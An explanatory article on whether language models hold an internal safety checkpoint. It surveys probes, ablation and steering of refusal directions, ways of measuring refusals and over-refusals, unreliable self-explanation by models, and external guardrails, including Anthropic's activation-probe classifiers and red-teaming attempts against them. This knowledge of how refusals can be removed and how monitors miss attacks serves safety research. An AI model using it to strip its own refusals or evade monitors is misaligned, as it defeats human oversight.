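# Whether language models contain an internal safety checkpoint

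## How a language model comes to refuse, and how its inside is studied

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these networks. When a user asks for something the developer has ruled out, the model usually declines, which is called a refusal. People often explain refusals by an internal safety checkpoint, a supposed part of the trained network that judges each request and either lets an answer through or blocks it. To find out whether such a part exists, researchers have mostly studied open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters (the billions of numbers set during training) so that outsiders can inspect the network and alter it while it runs.

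### From text to activations

The network first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. In Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with about eight billion parameters, the list is 4,096 numbers long. The list then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back. This running list is called the residual stream, and each token has its own. The numbers a network computes at any point while processing a text are called its activations at that point.

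Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of this research, write the step for one layer as follows, leaving out a rescaling operation:

h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream as the layer receives it, Attn is the output of the layer's attention heads, and MLP is the output of its feed-forward part. Layers only add to the residual stream, so at any depth it equals the starting list plus everything earlier components have added. Researchers can therefore ask how much a single component contributed. After the last layer, the network converts the list at the final token into a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

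An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. It assigns a weight to each token so far and adds a weighted mixture of information from them. The feed-forward part works on each token separately, and a single unit in it is called a neuron. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,152 heads. *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives 20,000 neurons as about 5.7% of the total in Llama-2 7B, an older model from Meta, which puts the total near 350,000.

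Barez and colleagues describe individual neurons that respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts, which is one reason researchers also look for directions. A direction is a fixed pattern across the whole residual stream, much as "north-east" is a pattern across two map coordinates. The strength of that pattern can vary from text to text.

Some newer models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer holds many alternative feed-forward parts, called experts, and uses only a few of them for any given token. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) excludes such models from its study of refusal because an effect traced to a layer might come from any one of its experts. Findings from simpler designs may or may not apply to these models.

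### The tokens between request and reply

Before a chatbot receives a request, software wraps it in a chat template, a fixed set of tokens that marks where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's turn begins. A few template tokens therefore always come between the last word of the request and the first word of the reply. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, call these post-instruction tokens and take their measurements there, as most later studies of refusal do.

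Studies examine activations at the template tokens because the whole request is available there and the reply has not yet begun. Attention in these models only looks backwards, so the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If refusal is determined before the model starts writing, some trace of it should appear at these positions. A study that examines only these positions cannot detect anything that happens later, while the model is writing the reply.

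### How models learn to refuse

The network first learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. It can then continue a document but does not reliably behave as an assistant. Chen and colleagues describe the two stages that usually follow. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the network on example conversations, some of which show refusals. In preference learning, the developer trains it on comparisons between replies. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses people's comparisons to train a second model that scores replies, and then trains the network to produce replies that score higher. Direct preference optimisation needs less computation because it trains the network directly on the compared pairs, without a second model.

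*How I Aligned Your Model*, a 2026 paper on safety training in many languages, first fine-tunes a model on examples and then has it answer each harmful prompt several times. When the answers include both a refusal and an unsafe reply, the two form a training pair with the refusal marked as better. The training set also contains short, harmless requests that share the form of the harmful ones and sometimes their sensitive wording. Without these, short task requests would appear in the safety data almost only with refusals, and a model could learn to refuse based on a request's form rather than its harm.

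Written principles also shape when a model refuses. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* explains that the company's earlier models learned either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on the user's prompt. For GPT-5, the company based training on the safety of the reply instead. It penalises replies that violate its safety policies, more heavily for worse violations, and rewards other replies for being helpful. A helpful reply can be a refusal that offers safe alternatives. OpenAI (2025) also lists among its safety measures a written Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about the text of safety rules before it answers.

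All of these procedures slightly adjust the model's parameters to make the desired replies more probable, without an engineer building and installing a refusal module. The adjusted parameters are ordinarily the same ones that produce grammar, arithmetic and recipes.

A distinct refusal mechanism could still exist, because training sometimes produces specialised parts that nobody designed. The standard example, which Barez and colleagues retell, is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. These heads appear rather suddenly during training, and removing them from small models damages the models' ability to continue repeated patterns. Refusal could have its own machinery or be spread across the rest of the model, and we can only find out by looking inside.

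The findings may also depend on how the model was trained. Nguyen and colleagues trained each of three base models to refuse in three ways: on example replies, on replies preceded by written reasoning about whether the request is safe, and on preferences. In Llama-3.1-8B, the largest measured effect on refusal came from a single attention head after training on examples, and from the feed-forward part of a late layer after training on reasoning. After preference training, the effect was spread over several feed-forward parts.

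A model may refuse because a request is harmful or because it does not know the answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) points out that ordinary chat models learn these two kinds of refusal at different stages and from different data, so an internal difference between them may only reflect how they were trained. The study therefore used its own models, trained on both kinds under one protocol.

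### Probes

Most of the evidence comes from four methods. The simplest is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations. A researcher runs the model on prompts with known labels, such as harmful and harmless, records the activations at one point in the model, and fits weights so that the weighted sum of the activations is high for one label and low for the other.

A probe can reach high accuracy even when its labels are random. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) trained probes on 48 prompts, half on topics that are politically sensitive in China and half on matched ordinary topics. The probes sorted these training prompts with 100% accuracy at every layer examined, in all nine models. Probes trained to separate food from technology also reached 100%. When Frank shuffled the labels at random, probes in Qwen3-8B still reached 100% from the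 third layer onwards. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026), a follow-up that looks for the components behind refusal, also reports perfect scores on arbitrary labels.

The probe has 4,096 adjustable weights and only 48 training prompts, so some set of weights will fit almost any division of those prompts into two groups, including a meaningless one. The remedy is to test the probe on prompts that weren't used to train it. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, accuracy on the shuffled labels then fell to about 50%, which is chance, while accuracy on the true labels ranged from 73% to 100% across eight models. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting the gap between accuracy on the real labels and accuracy on random ones. This gap, called selectivity, is zero on Frank's training prompts.

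A probe that passes this test shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the network uses it. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a standard review of the method, warned that the conclusions one can draw from a successful probe are less obvious than they seem. For example, nobody would take Frank's food probe as evidence of a food checkpoint. A failed probe proves little either, since the information may be present in a form that a simple classifier cannot detect. To learn whether the network relies on the information, one has to alter it and observe the effect.

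### Ablation

Ablation means removing a component or a direction and observing how the model's behaviour changes. To ablate a component such as an attention head, the researcher sets its output to zero or to an average value. To ablate a direction, the researcher uses a projection, which is easier to understand with two numbers than with 4,096.

Suppose the activation is (5, 0) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), a pattern of length 1. The strength of the direction in the activation is the sum of the products, 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3. The part of the activation that lies along the direction is 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4). Subtracting it leaves (3.2, −2.4). The strength of the direction in what remains is 3.2 × 0.6 − 2.4 × 0.8 = 0, so the direction has gone. In general, with h the activation and r the direction:

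h_new = h − (h · r) r

Both coordinates changed, even though the second was zero to begin with. A direction is spread across coordinates, so setting one of them to zero does not remove it. Removing a direction leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. For example, the pattern (−0.8, 0.6) has strength −4 both before and after the removal. Arditi and colleagues use this projection to remove the refusal direction, which is the average difference in activations between requests that call for refusal and ordinary ones.

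If a model stops refusing after an ablation but otherwise works as before, the removed part was necessary for refusal, at least in that model and on those prompts. Its other abilities matter to this test because a network with enough damage will stop doing everything, including refusing. If refusals continue, the removed part may still have played a role in them, since networks often hold the same information in several places and other components may make up for the loss.

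### Steering

In steering, the researcher instead adds a direction to the activations and observes what behaviour appears. In the example, adding twice the direction to the remainder gives (3.2, −2.4) + (1.2, 1.6) = (4.4, −0.8), which has strength 2 along the direction. If adding a direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, that direction is sufficient to produce refusal.

This is evidence of causal influence, but the addition may push activations to values that no ordinary text would produce, or trigger refusal by a route the network does not normally take. Barez and colleagues also point out that a direction which steers refusal may be only one of several ways the network represents it. Steering can also damage the model's other abilities. When Nguyen and colleagues steered the version of Llama-3.1-8B that they had trained on example replies, its accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge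 test fell from 35.5% to zero at the strongest level. Guessing among four options would have scored about 25%, so the model was no longer giving usable answers, and a count of its refusals under those conditions would mean little.

### Activation swaps

An activation swap, also called patching or interchange, replaces one component's activation with the value it takes on a matched prompt. Frank's follow-up describes two versions. In the test of necessity, the model runs on a sensitive prompt while one head receives its activation from a matched ordinary prompt. If the tendency to refuse weakens, the head was carrying something specific to the sensitive content. In the test of sufficiency, the model runs on the ordinary prompt with the head's activation from the sensitive one, to see whether the tendency to refuse grows.

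Researchers usually measure a model's tendency to refuse as the score of a first token typical of refusals minus the score of one typical of answers. Nguyen and colleagues express the effect of a swap as a fraction of the gap between the two prompts on this measure. Suppose the difference is 4 on the harmful prompt and −2 on the harmless one. If a swap lowers the harmful prompt's difference to 1, it has closed 3 points of the 6-point gap, so its effect is 0.5.

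Swaps improve on the cruder interventions because the inserted value is one the network itself computed on a real text. But the two prompts need to be closely matched, because the swap carries across any differences in topic or phrasing along with the difference in harm. The usual measure is also limited to one token. Chen and colleagues, who swap neuron activations between a model before and after safety training, repeat the swap at every new token so they can judge whole replies. They also run the experiment on randomly chosen neurons, with the same number in each layer, to rule out the possibility that any large enough set would have the same effect.

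Even careful work of this kind tends to explain a behaviour only partly. According to Barez and colleagues, the components that researchers identify as the mechanism for a behaviour together typically explain 60–80% of the variation in it.

### Counting refusals

Many of these experiments count refusals, so they need a way to identify them. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a guide to testing applications built on language models, lists three common approaches: searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", using a classifier trained for the purpose, or asking a general language model to judge. Arditi and colleagues search for phrases and use a separate model to judge whether the reply contains harmful content. They keep the two scores separate because a reply can contain none of the refusal phrases and still be gibberish.

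Phrase matching misses polite evasions. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested it on 200 replies from 32 models, and it missed 41 of the 94 refusals that human readers had identified, mostly ones in indirect language. A trained judge model agreed with the human verdict about as well as the humans agreed with one another. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found a smaller gap between the two methods on XSTest, a set of unsafe requests and harmless ones that resemble them. Phrase matching agreed with human labels 90.0% of the time, and a judge model called WildGuard agreed 96.3% of the time.

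AI judges can also be unreliable. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank found that they reported political evasion two to three times as often as human raters did. Judges may also use different definitions of refusal. The instructions in *WildGuard* (2024) exclude a reply that first declines and then answers anyway. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) counts such a reply as a refusal, because its label records only whether the refusing sentence is present. An intervention that restored the answer but left the opening apology in place would therefore count as a success only under *WildGuard*'s definition.

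The widest discrepancy comes from using a judge that doesn't measure refusal. Nguyen and colleagues scored the same version of Gemma-2-9B on harmless XSTest requests in two ways. Phrase matching gave a refusal rate of 36.0%, and Llama Guard 3, a judging model from Meta, gave 0.0%. Llama Guard 3 classifies content as safe or unsafe, and a needless refusal is safe. They also had to remove the written reasoning that some of their models produce before replying, so that they scored only the reply.

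A count of refusals can also include refusals that the model did not produce. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests commercial models on biological research questions, notes that in one of its runs the overwhelming majority of refusals by Anthropic's models were blocks returned by a content filter in the company's interface. Such a filter is an external check, separate software that inspects a request or reply and can block it, so these refusals are not evidence about what happens inside the model.

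## What people mean by a safety checkpoint

"Internal safety checkpoint" has no agreed definition. Researchers, journalists and writers of popular guides describe different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another. The word "checkpoint" also has meanings unrelated to the claim that a model checks each request before answering it. In machine learning, it usually means a saved copy of a model from partway through its training. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of the risks of AI agents (programs in which a model carries out tasks with tools), uses the word for seven labels, such as planning and tool execution, that researchers attach to an unsafe run after it has ended.

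### A yes-or-no judgement

The clearest version of the claim appears in *Researchers Pioneer New Technique to Stop LLMs from Giving Users Unsafe Responses*, a 2026 press release from North Carolina State University. According to the release, current safety training leads a model to treat a request as "binary, either safe or unsafe". The model decides which when it begins to generate its response, and then either answers or declines. The release also says that the researchers found safety-critical "neurons" that help determine which it does.

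Li and Kim (2026) are more guarded in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, the research behind the release. They propose that safety training teaches a model to choose a "reasoning direction", either fulfilling a harmful request or refusing it, and gives the model a few standard ways to refuse. They interpret this choice as binary classification, or sorting into two classes. But one can describe any model that answers some requests and refuses others this way, whether or not it has a part that does the sorting.

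Li and Kim infer the choice from distances between activations, and they acknowledge that their results do not capture everything that safety training changes. They found a preference for refusing in every layer and at each step of generation, which fits poorly with a single decision at the start of the answer. They concluded that safety training works "at multiple levels". In another paper, *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals* (2025), they criticised existing training methods because these are often based on the assumption that models will learn the safety judgement implicitly. If they are right, developers hope that training will produce this judgement but cannot assume that it does.

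*Tripwire* (2026), which proposes a defence built on individual neurons, emphasises location more. It attributes safety behaviour to a "remarkably small fraction of neurons" and conjectures that these neurons have a detection role, in which they become active on harmful input, and a refusal role, in which their continued activity triggers the later computation that writes the refusal. An experiment could confirm either role without confirming the other, since a neuron may respond to harmful requests without affecting the reply.

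### A pipeline of checks

In *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026) hypothesise that language models have several safety checkpoints instead of one, with separate mechanisms at successive stages of a "sequential pipeline". Their Four-Checkpoint Framework sorts the supposed mechanisms by whether they act on the request or the reply, and by whether they respond to literal wording or the intent behind it.

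The evidence comes entirely from the models' replies. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju sent requests to three commercial models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the replies. They reasoned that if the stages are separate, the models should refuse requests aimed at some stages more than others, and the results showed this pattern. A single mechanism that handles some kinds of request better than others would produce the same pattern. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju had also fixed the four categories before testing, so every result had to fall into one of them.

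Dhahbi and Thimmaraju concede that they "cannot formally prove why" the models behaved as they did, and they leave the study of activations to future work. They also note that the companies keep their exact defences secret, so some of the refusals may have come from external checks.

### Switches, filters and layers

Popular writing tends to describe refusal in mechanical terms. gu-log's *The AI refusal switch may live in 0.1% of neurons*, a blog post about a neuron study, also uses "handbrake", "safety gate" and "control box". All of these suggest a small device that does one job. AI Apps for Authors' *Guardrails*, a guide for fiction writers, attributes refusals to a "filter", which it describes as often a separate, smaller model running beside the main one. A reader of both could easily confuse the switch with the filter, though only the switch is supposed to be inside the network.

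The word "layer" is also ambiguous because it can refer to a part of the network or to a behavior added by later training. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026), a study of a Classical Chinese language model, uses the second sense when it calls trained refusal an "externally imposed behavioral layer". The phrase means that learning language does not by itself produce refusal, so later training has to add it. Refusal added this way could still involve every layer of the network, such as all 36 in Qwen3-8B.

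The journalist Arthur Holland Michel was more cautious in an October 2026 article for Technology Review, which Guillaud (2026) summarises in French in *De la difficulté à « faire dire non à l’IA »*. In Michel's account, a model will probably decline a request that statistically resembles those it learned to reject, but never with complete reliability. He adds that even when researchers believe they have found all the components behind a refusal, others they cannot detect may contribute. Michel compares this to hearing from a mechanic that nobody knows exactly what happens when he presses his car's brake. The comparison conveys the uncertainty well, but it assumes that a language model has a part corresponding to the brake that engineers put in a car, and nobody has established that it does.

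### A definition in five conditions

One can turn these descriptions into a definition strict enough to test. An internal safety checkpoint is a part of the trained network that meets five conditions:

1. It gives a verdict on the request, distinct from the network's understanding of the topic.
2. It has a small, identifiable location.
3. Every refusal passes through it.
4. It affects refusal and little else.
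5. Its verdict has two values, and the network settles it at a fixed moment before the answer.

A verdict on whether to refuse a request is distinct from a representation of its topic. A question about the history of arsenic poisoning and a request for help poisoning a neighbour both concern poison, and the network has to represent poison to answer the history question well. To find a verdict, researchers need prompts that match in topic but differ in whether the model should refuse. Otherwise, a probe that separates harmful from harmless prompts may be detecting their subject matter.

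"Small" has no natural cut-off. One of the 1,152 attention heads in Qwen3-8B would clearly qualify, but 300 would not. Percentages can mislead, because 0.1% of the roughly 350,000 neurons in Llama-2 7B is still 350 neurons, and they may lie in many different layers. Directions are even harder to judge, because a direction can appear at many depths and finding one does not show which components produce it.

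"Every refusal" means every refusal on safety grounds, since declining a request because the model lacks the information to answer doesn't require a safety verdict. This condition is the hardest to meet. If researchers ablate a component and the model stops refusing requests about weapons, they have shown that those refusals depend on the component. They still have to test requests about fraud or self-harm, requests in other languages, and requests with unusual phrasing. If even one kind of refusal survives the ablation, that counts against the condition, provided that the ablation was complete and no other component compensated for the loss.

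A checkpoint must affect little besides refusal, which distinguishes it from general machinery that refusal also uses. If ablating an attention head stops refusals but also spoils the model's grammar, the head probably does something more basic. Li and Kim report "complex units" that contribute to both safety and usefulness.

The last condition excludes a tendency that is stronger for some requests than for others, as well as a verdict that keeps changing while the model writes. If the network reaches a verdict before the model starts writing, that verdict should already be present at the template tokens.

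A network can meet some of these conditions and fail others. It might compute a clear verdict on each request but spread the computation over hundreds of components. Or all refusals might depend on one attention head that also has many other functions. It would be accurate to call that head "a component that refusal depends on", but calling it a "checkpoint" would imply that researchers had found a component specialised for judging requests.

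### A filter, a thermostat and a habit

Suppose a company runs a small classifier that reads each request and blocks some before they reach the chatbot's model. The classifier makes a yes-or-no decision at a fixed moment. Engineers know exactly where it runs, and they can switch it off without changing the model's other abilities. But it is an external check, because it is not part of the trained network. It also doesn't account for every refusal, since the model can still decline a request that the classifier lets through.

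hadad (2026), in *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, makes this distinction. It separates a safeguard block, in which the system stops and tells the user that safeguards flagged the conversation, from the familiar message of apology. Users can tell the two apart only if the company labels them. A filter that returned "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" would look just like a refusal by the model.

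A thermostat compares the temperature with a set level and turns the heating on or off. It has one location, two outputs and one job. It works without understanding comfort, and the definition of a checkpoint does not require understanding, so quite a simple mechanism inside a network could count as one. But a thermostat checks continuously, and a network that likewise reassessed the request at every new token would not meet the requirement that the verdict be settled at a fixed moment.

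A mechanism could appear to judge harm when it only detects alarming words. For example, a neuron might become more active with each alarming word and trigger a refusal above a certain level. It would block a request for poison, but also a question from someone who had swallowed poison by accident. If a researcher tested it only on harmful prompts full of alarming words and harmless prompts without any, it would score perfectly.

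The third case is a person who never lends money. Friends can predict the refusal, and it comes quickly, but nobody would conclude that every refusal passes through one small part of the brain. The habit may draw on the memory of an unpaid debt, general caution and a dislike of quarrels, which also shape much of the person's other behavior. The person may also start to agree and then back out halfway through a sentence. A language model could likewise refuse very consistently without having a checkpoint.

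### What outside behaviour leaves open

Two models could differ inside yet give the same reply to every request, so testing their replies could not tell them apart. One might have a component that outputs yes or no, while in the other, many components might each make a typical first word of a refusal slightly more or less probable.

Even the apparent sharpness of refusal is poor evidence of a two-valued verdict. Let d be the usual measure of a model's tendency to refuse, the score of a typical refusal token minus that of a typical answer token. If these are the only two possible first tokens, then:

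probability of refusal = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The model refuses about 98% of the time when d is 4 and about 2% of the time when d is −4. The probability of refusal is between 40% and 60% only when d is between about −0.4 and 0.4. A score that varies smoothly across requests can therefore produce behaviour that looks almost all-or-nothing.

*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) reports behaviour of this kind. The study put 300 requests to four models, each in three versions (the original and two paraphrases), and calculated how often each model refused each request. With one reply to each version, the refusal rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Gondil concludes that the models' behaviour is rarely ambiguous because almost no request had a rate between 40% and 60%, but that gap follows from the limited set of possible rates.

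The result also depends on how one counts partial refusals, in which a model declines one part of a request and offers help with another. When Gondil stopped counting these as refusals, the measured accuracy of the Claude and GPT models at predicting their own refusals changed by 15 to 32 percentage points. For Llama 3.1 405B, which tends to refuse outright or not at all, it changed by 0.3 points. One can't infer from either kind of refusal whether the model's internal verdict is yes-or-no or graded. A yes-or-no verdict could lead to a partial refusal if training had taught the model to offer alternatives, and a graded tendency to refuse could lead to an outright refusal.

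### A model's account of its own safety check

A chatbot that has declined a request may say, if the user asks why, that its safety check flagged the request. The same network that produced the refusal also generates this explanation, and it learned from a great deal of writing about AI, in which filters and guardrails are common. It could hardly have learned an accurate account of its own workings from that writing. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) acknowledges that the company's own developers do not understand how its models do most of what they do.

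Researchers have doubted such explanations for some time. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* argued that they do not reflect the process that produced the output. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) says they are often plausible but may be unrelated to the computation behind a decision. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites psychological research from 1977 onwards which found that people also often make up explanations for their own behaviour. The person who never lends money may sincerely give a reason that has little to do with the habit.

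*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) counts a self-description as introspection only if it is accurate and was caused by the process it describes. To study the difference between accuracy and introspection, the researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model to make choices for 100 fictitious characters, each with hidden preferences. One character, for example, might care more about a washing machine's noise than its price. The training data showed only the choices. In a separate conversation, the researchers then asked the model how much weight each feature carried.

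The model learned to make good choices long before it could describe them accurately. In a copy saved early in training, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its descriptions correlated at only about 0.25 with its choices. In a later copy, these figures were 0.92 and 0.83. Some smaller models also learned to choose well, but their descriptions ended up negatively correlated with their choices. By analogy, a model that refuses reliably may still describe its refusals inaccurately.

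Atkinson and colleagues also compared the parts of the network that mattered for choosing with those that mattered for describing. In models that described themselves accurately, both tasks relied most on layer 38. In the inaccurate models, describing still relied most on layer 38, but choosing relied most on layer 49. The researchers could tell the two groups apart without reading the descriptions, but only because they had access to the network's internals.

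An accurate report can also come from something simpler than self-inspection. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a measurement inside the network exceeds a threshold. The rule's reports could be reliable even though it has no representation of the network's state as such. They also tested whether four open-weight models could tell when researchers had added a direction to their activations. The models often reported an intervention when only the wording of the prompt had pushed them towards a concept. Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence so far does not establish that language models monitor their own states.

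Other results are more favourable. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identified internal components that influence whether a model reports an intervention of this kind, and at which position. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence that models have special access to their own states "mixed". The introspection study also requires that the model not infer its report from text it has already produced. A chatbot's explanation of a refusal rarely meets this requirement, because the model can usually read the refusal in the conversation.

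Reasoning that a model writes before its reply can affect what the model does, because later tokens draw on it. This reasoning may still be incomplete. The survey describes experiments in which researchers put hints about the answer in a prompt. The models used the hints but mentioned them in only a minority of their reasoning traces.

Models are better at predicting whether they will refuse. Gondil asked each model whether it would refuse a request, then gave it that request in a fresh conversation. The predictions were right 95.7% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 93.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, 88.9% for GPT-5.2 and 80.0% for Llama 3.1 405B. On requests that a model refused in some versions and answered in others, accuracy fell to between 56% and 79%. Gondil takes the high overall scores as a sign that safety training creates representations of harm that a model can consult.

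Someone who read only the requests could predict refusals about as well. Two-thirds of the requests were safe, edgy or borderline, a sixth were labelled "likely harmful", and a sixth were clearly harmful. Gondil gives a refusal rate of 0.3% for the borderline requests and 57% for the likely harmful ones. If the models answered all the safe and edgy requests and refused all the clearly harmful ones, someone who predicted refusal for the two harmful groups and an answer for everything else would be right about 93% of the time.

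## Checks that were built on purpose, around the model and inside it

Many chatbots literally have a safety checkpoint if "chatbot" means the whole product, including the checks the company runs around the model. Engineers chose where these checks run and what results they can return, so nobody has to infer from the model's behaviour that they exist.

### The path of a request

GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot for questions about its services, has unusually open documentation. In *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* (2026), its developers describe input guardrails, which inspect what the user wrote, and output guardrails, which inspect what the model wrote. When someone asks how to renew a passport, the software gives the question to a language model, which checks for a jailbreak, meaning an attempt to get round the system's restrictions, and returns "pass" or "fail". If the question passes,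 the chatbot's model writes an answer. The software then gives that answer to a language model along with numbered rules on such things as personal information, illegal advice and political rhetoric. This model returns "False" if the answer is acceptable, or "True" followed by the numbers of the rules the answer broke. The software can then deliver the answer or withhold it.

Each guardrail is "another call to the LLM", so the check is itself a language model. It is as hard to see how that model reaches "pass" or "fail" as it is to see how the chatbot reaches a refusal. The arrangement is a checkpoint because the ordinary program code around the model is written to receive one of a few fixed results. The developers can also ask the guardrail model to explain a result, but its answer may be no more reliable than a chatbot's explanation of its own refusal.

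OpenAI runs extra checks on only some requests, including some about biology and cybersecurity. According to its help page *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, an automated check may run before a response on these subjects reaches the user. This applies to ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the API, which lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models. The check can delay the response, and the product may withhold content that it can't provide safely. OpenAI says a notice about a check does not by itself mean the user broke its rules, and it asks people whose harmless requests are repeatedly blocked to report the exact message they received.

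Checking in stages saves money. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, describes a system that OpenAI documented in 2025. A fast classifier decides whether a conversation concerns a high-risk subject such as biology, and a second classifier, which costs more to run, checks the conversation only if it does. A design like this would explain why some requests take longer than others, although the help page does not give the reason.

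A check can also pass the request to a different model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on the testing of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, reports that customers whose API requests were flagged by the company's safety software received a refusal, but could choose to have an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, try the same prompt. When the testing company Artificial Analysis ran its general intelligence tests, about 8% of the tasks went to the older model. Ordinary use triggered the filters less often. In Anthropic's early figures, which appear in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, more than 95% of sessions had no such switch.

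### Refusals by the service and refusals by the model

A refusal can come from an external check run by the service or from the trained model itself, and a user often cannot tell which.

Interconnects notes that users see an explicit notice when Fable 5's cybersecurity and biology filters are triggered. Without such a notice, the other clues are ambiguous. An output check may block a reply that the model would have given, and the user never sees the blocked text. A long pause could mean that a check is running or that the model is reasoning. If the service passes the request to another model, that model may refuse independently.

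Repeating the request later doesn't settle the matter either. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio regularly runs its 542-prompt BioTIER benchmark on models from ten developers. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that most scores were flat between early October and early November 2026, but one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless biology prompts rose from about 37% to 57%. A jump like this could come from loosening an external check without changing the network, or from replacing the network with a new version under the same name, and the scores alone don't show which happened.

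The same problem affects comparisons between models. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a Safety Index that combines five evaluations and rewards models for refusing harmful requests while answering harmless ones. The testers reach proprietary models through the companies' own interfaces but run open-weight models locally, without safety classifiers. This setup suits Artificial Analysis' aim of simulating what a motivated person could get from each model, since that person would face a proprietary model's external checks but could run an open-weight model without any. However, only a proprietary model's score can include refusals by the service, so a higher score for a proprietary model does not show that its network is more inclined to refuse. The launch article accordingly distinguishes API refusals from model refusals.

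In May 2026, *RefusalBench* tested 19 models on identical biology prompts and found rates of outright refusal from 0.1% to 94.6%. The odds of refusal were about 21 times as high through Anthropic's API as elsewhere, enough to raise an even chance of refusal to about 95%. That estimate is rough, with a plausible range of 5.7 to 77.6 after accounting for each model having answered many prompts. But 99.8% of the outright refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same safety-policy code, and *RefusalBench* concludes that the effect comes from how testers accessed the models rather than from the models' parameters.

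### Classifiers that read the model's activations

Some checks fall between these two categories because they use a probe that reads the model's activations while the model runs. The developer trains the probe separately, and the model would produce the same text without it. But the probe depends on the model's own computations, unlike a separate system that reads only the conversation.

Anthropic's earlier system, Constitutional Classifiers, used one classifier to check the request and another to check the reply alone. A harmful reply can look harmless without the request, so the second classifier could miss it. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the request and reply together, then added a probe to reduce the compute required.

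At each token, the probe joins the activations from every layer into one list and computes a weighted sum of them, which gives a running score for harm. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

Training such a probe raises a problem of timing. The labels apply to whole conversations, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared paragraph, because the labels disagree. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over 16 tokens and then weight each position in the training loss:

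w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z_s / τ)

Here z_t is the averaged score at token t, the sum runs over all scored positions s, and τ controls how sharply the weighting favours high scores. The researchers set τ to 1, so a position with a score of 3 counts about 148 times (e⁵) as much as one with a score of −2. The probe can rate the opening paragraph harmless at almost no penalty and raise its score when the harm appears. A confident alarm in a harmless conversation incurs a heavy penalty, because a single alarm can cut off the rest of a reply when the probe is in use.

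In the finished system the probe monitors every conversation. When its score exceeds a threshold, the conversation goes to a second classifier, which Anthropic made by further training Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The system then combines the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe gave 2 and the classifier −3, the result would be 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, so the classifier's negative score would outweigh the probe's positive one.

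Anthropic ran this system in a "shadow deployment" on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. A system in shadow deployment normally scores live traffic without affecting what users receive, so the trial does not show that this version was later used to block replies. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the complete system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges it escalated were flagged. The paper compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its original system. The improvement looks smaller when compared with the researchers' own rebuilt version of that system, which flagged 0.073%, and two of their intermediate designs flagged slightly less than the final one.

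Anthropic also paid people to try to defeat each design. They found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final system and five in about 569,000 on a version without the probe. The rate is lower for the final system, but with so few discoveries, the difference could easily be due to luck.

The probe missed about 1.4% of recorded attacks when it read all the layers, and it did worse with fewer. A simple classifier therefore does not seem able to get all the information about harm from any one layer. The separate classifiers shared more mistakes with each other than with the probe, which suggests that the activations contain information that a separate classifier tends to miss. Like any probe result, this does not show that the model uses the information when it refuses. The probe can even flag an exchange because the model is answering a request it should have declined.

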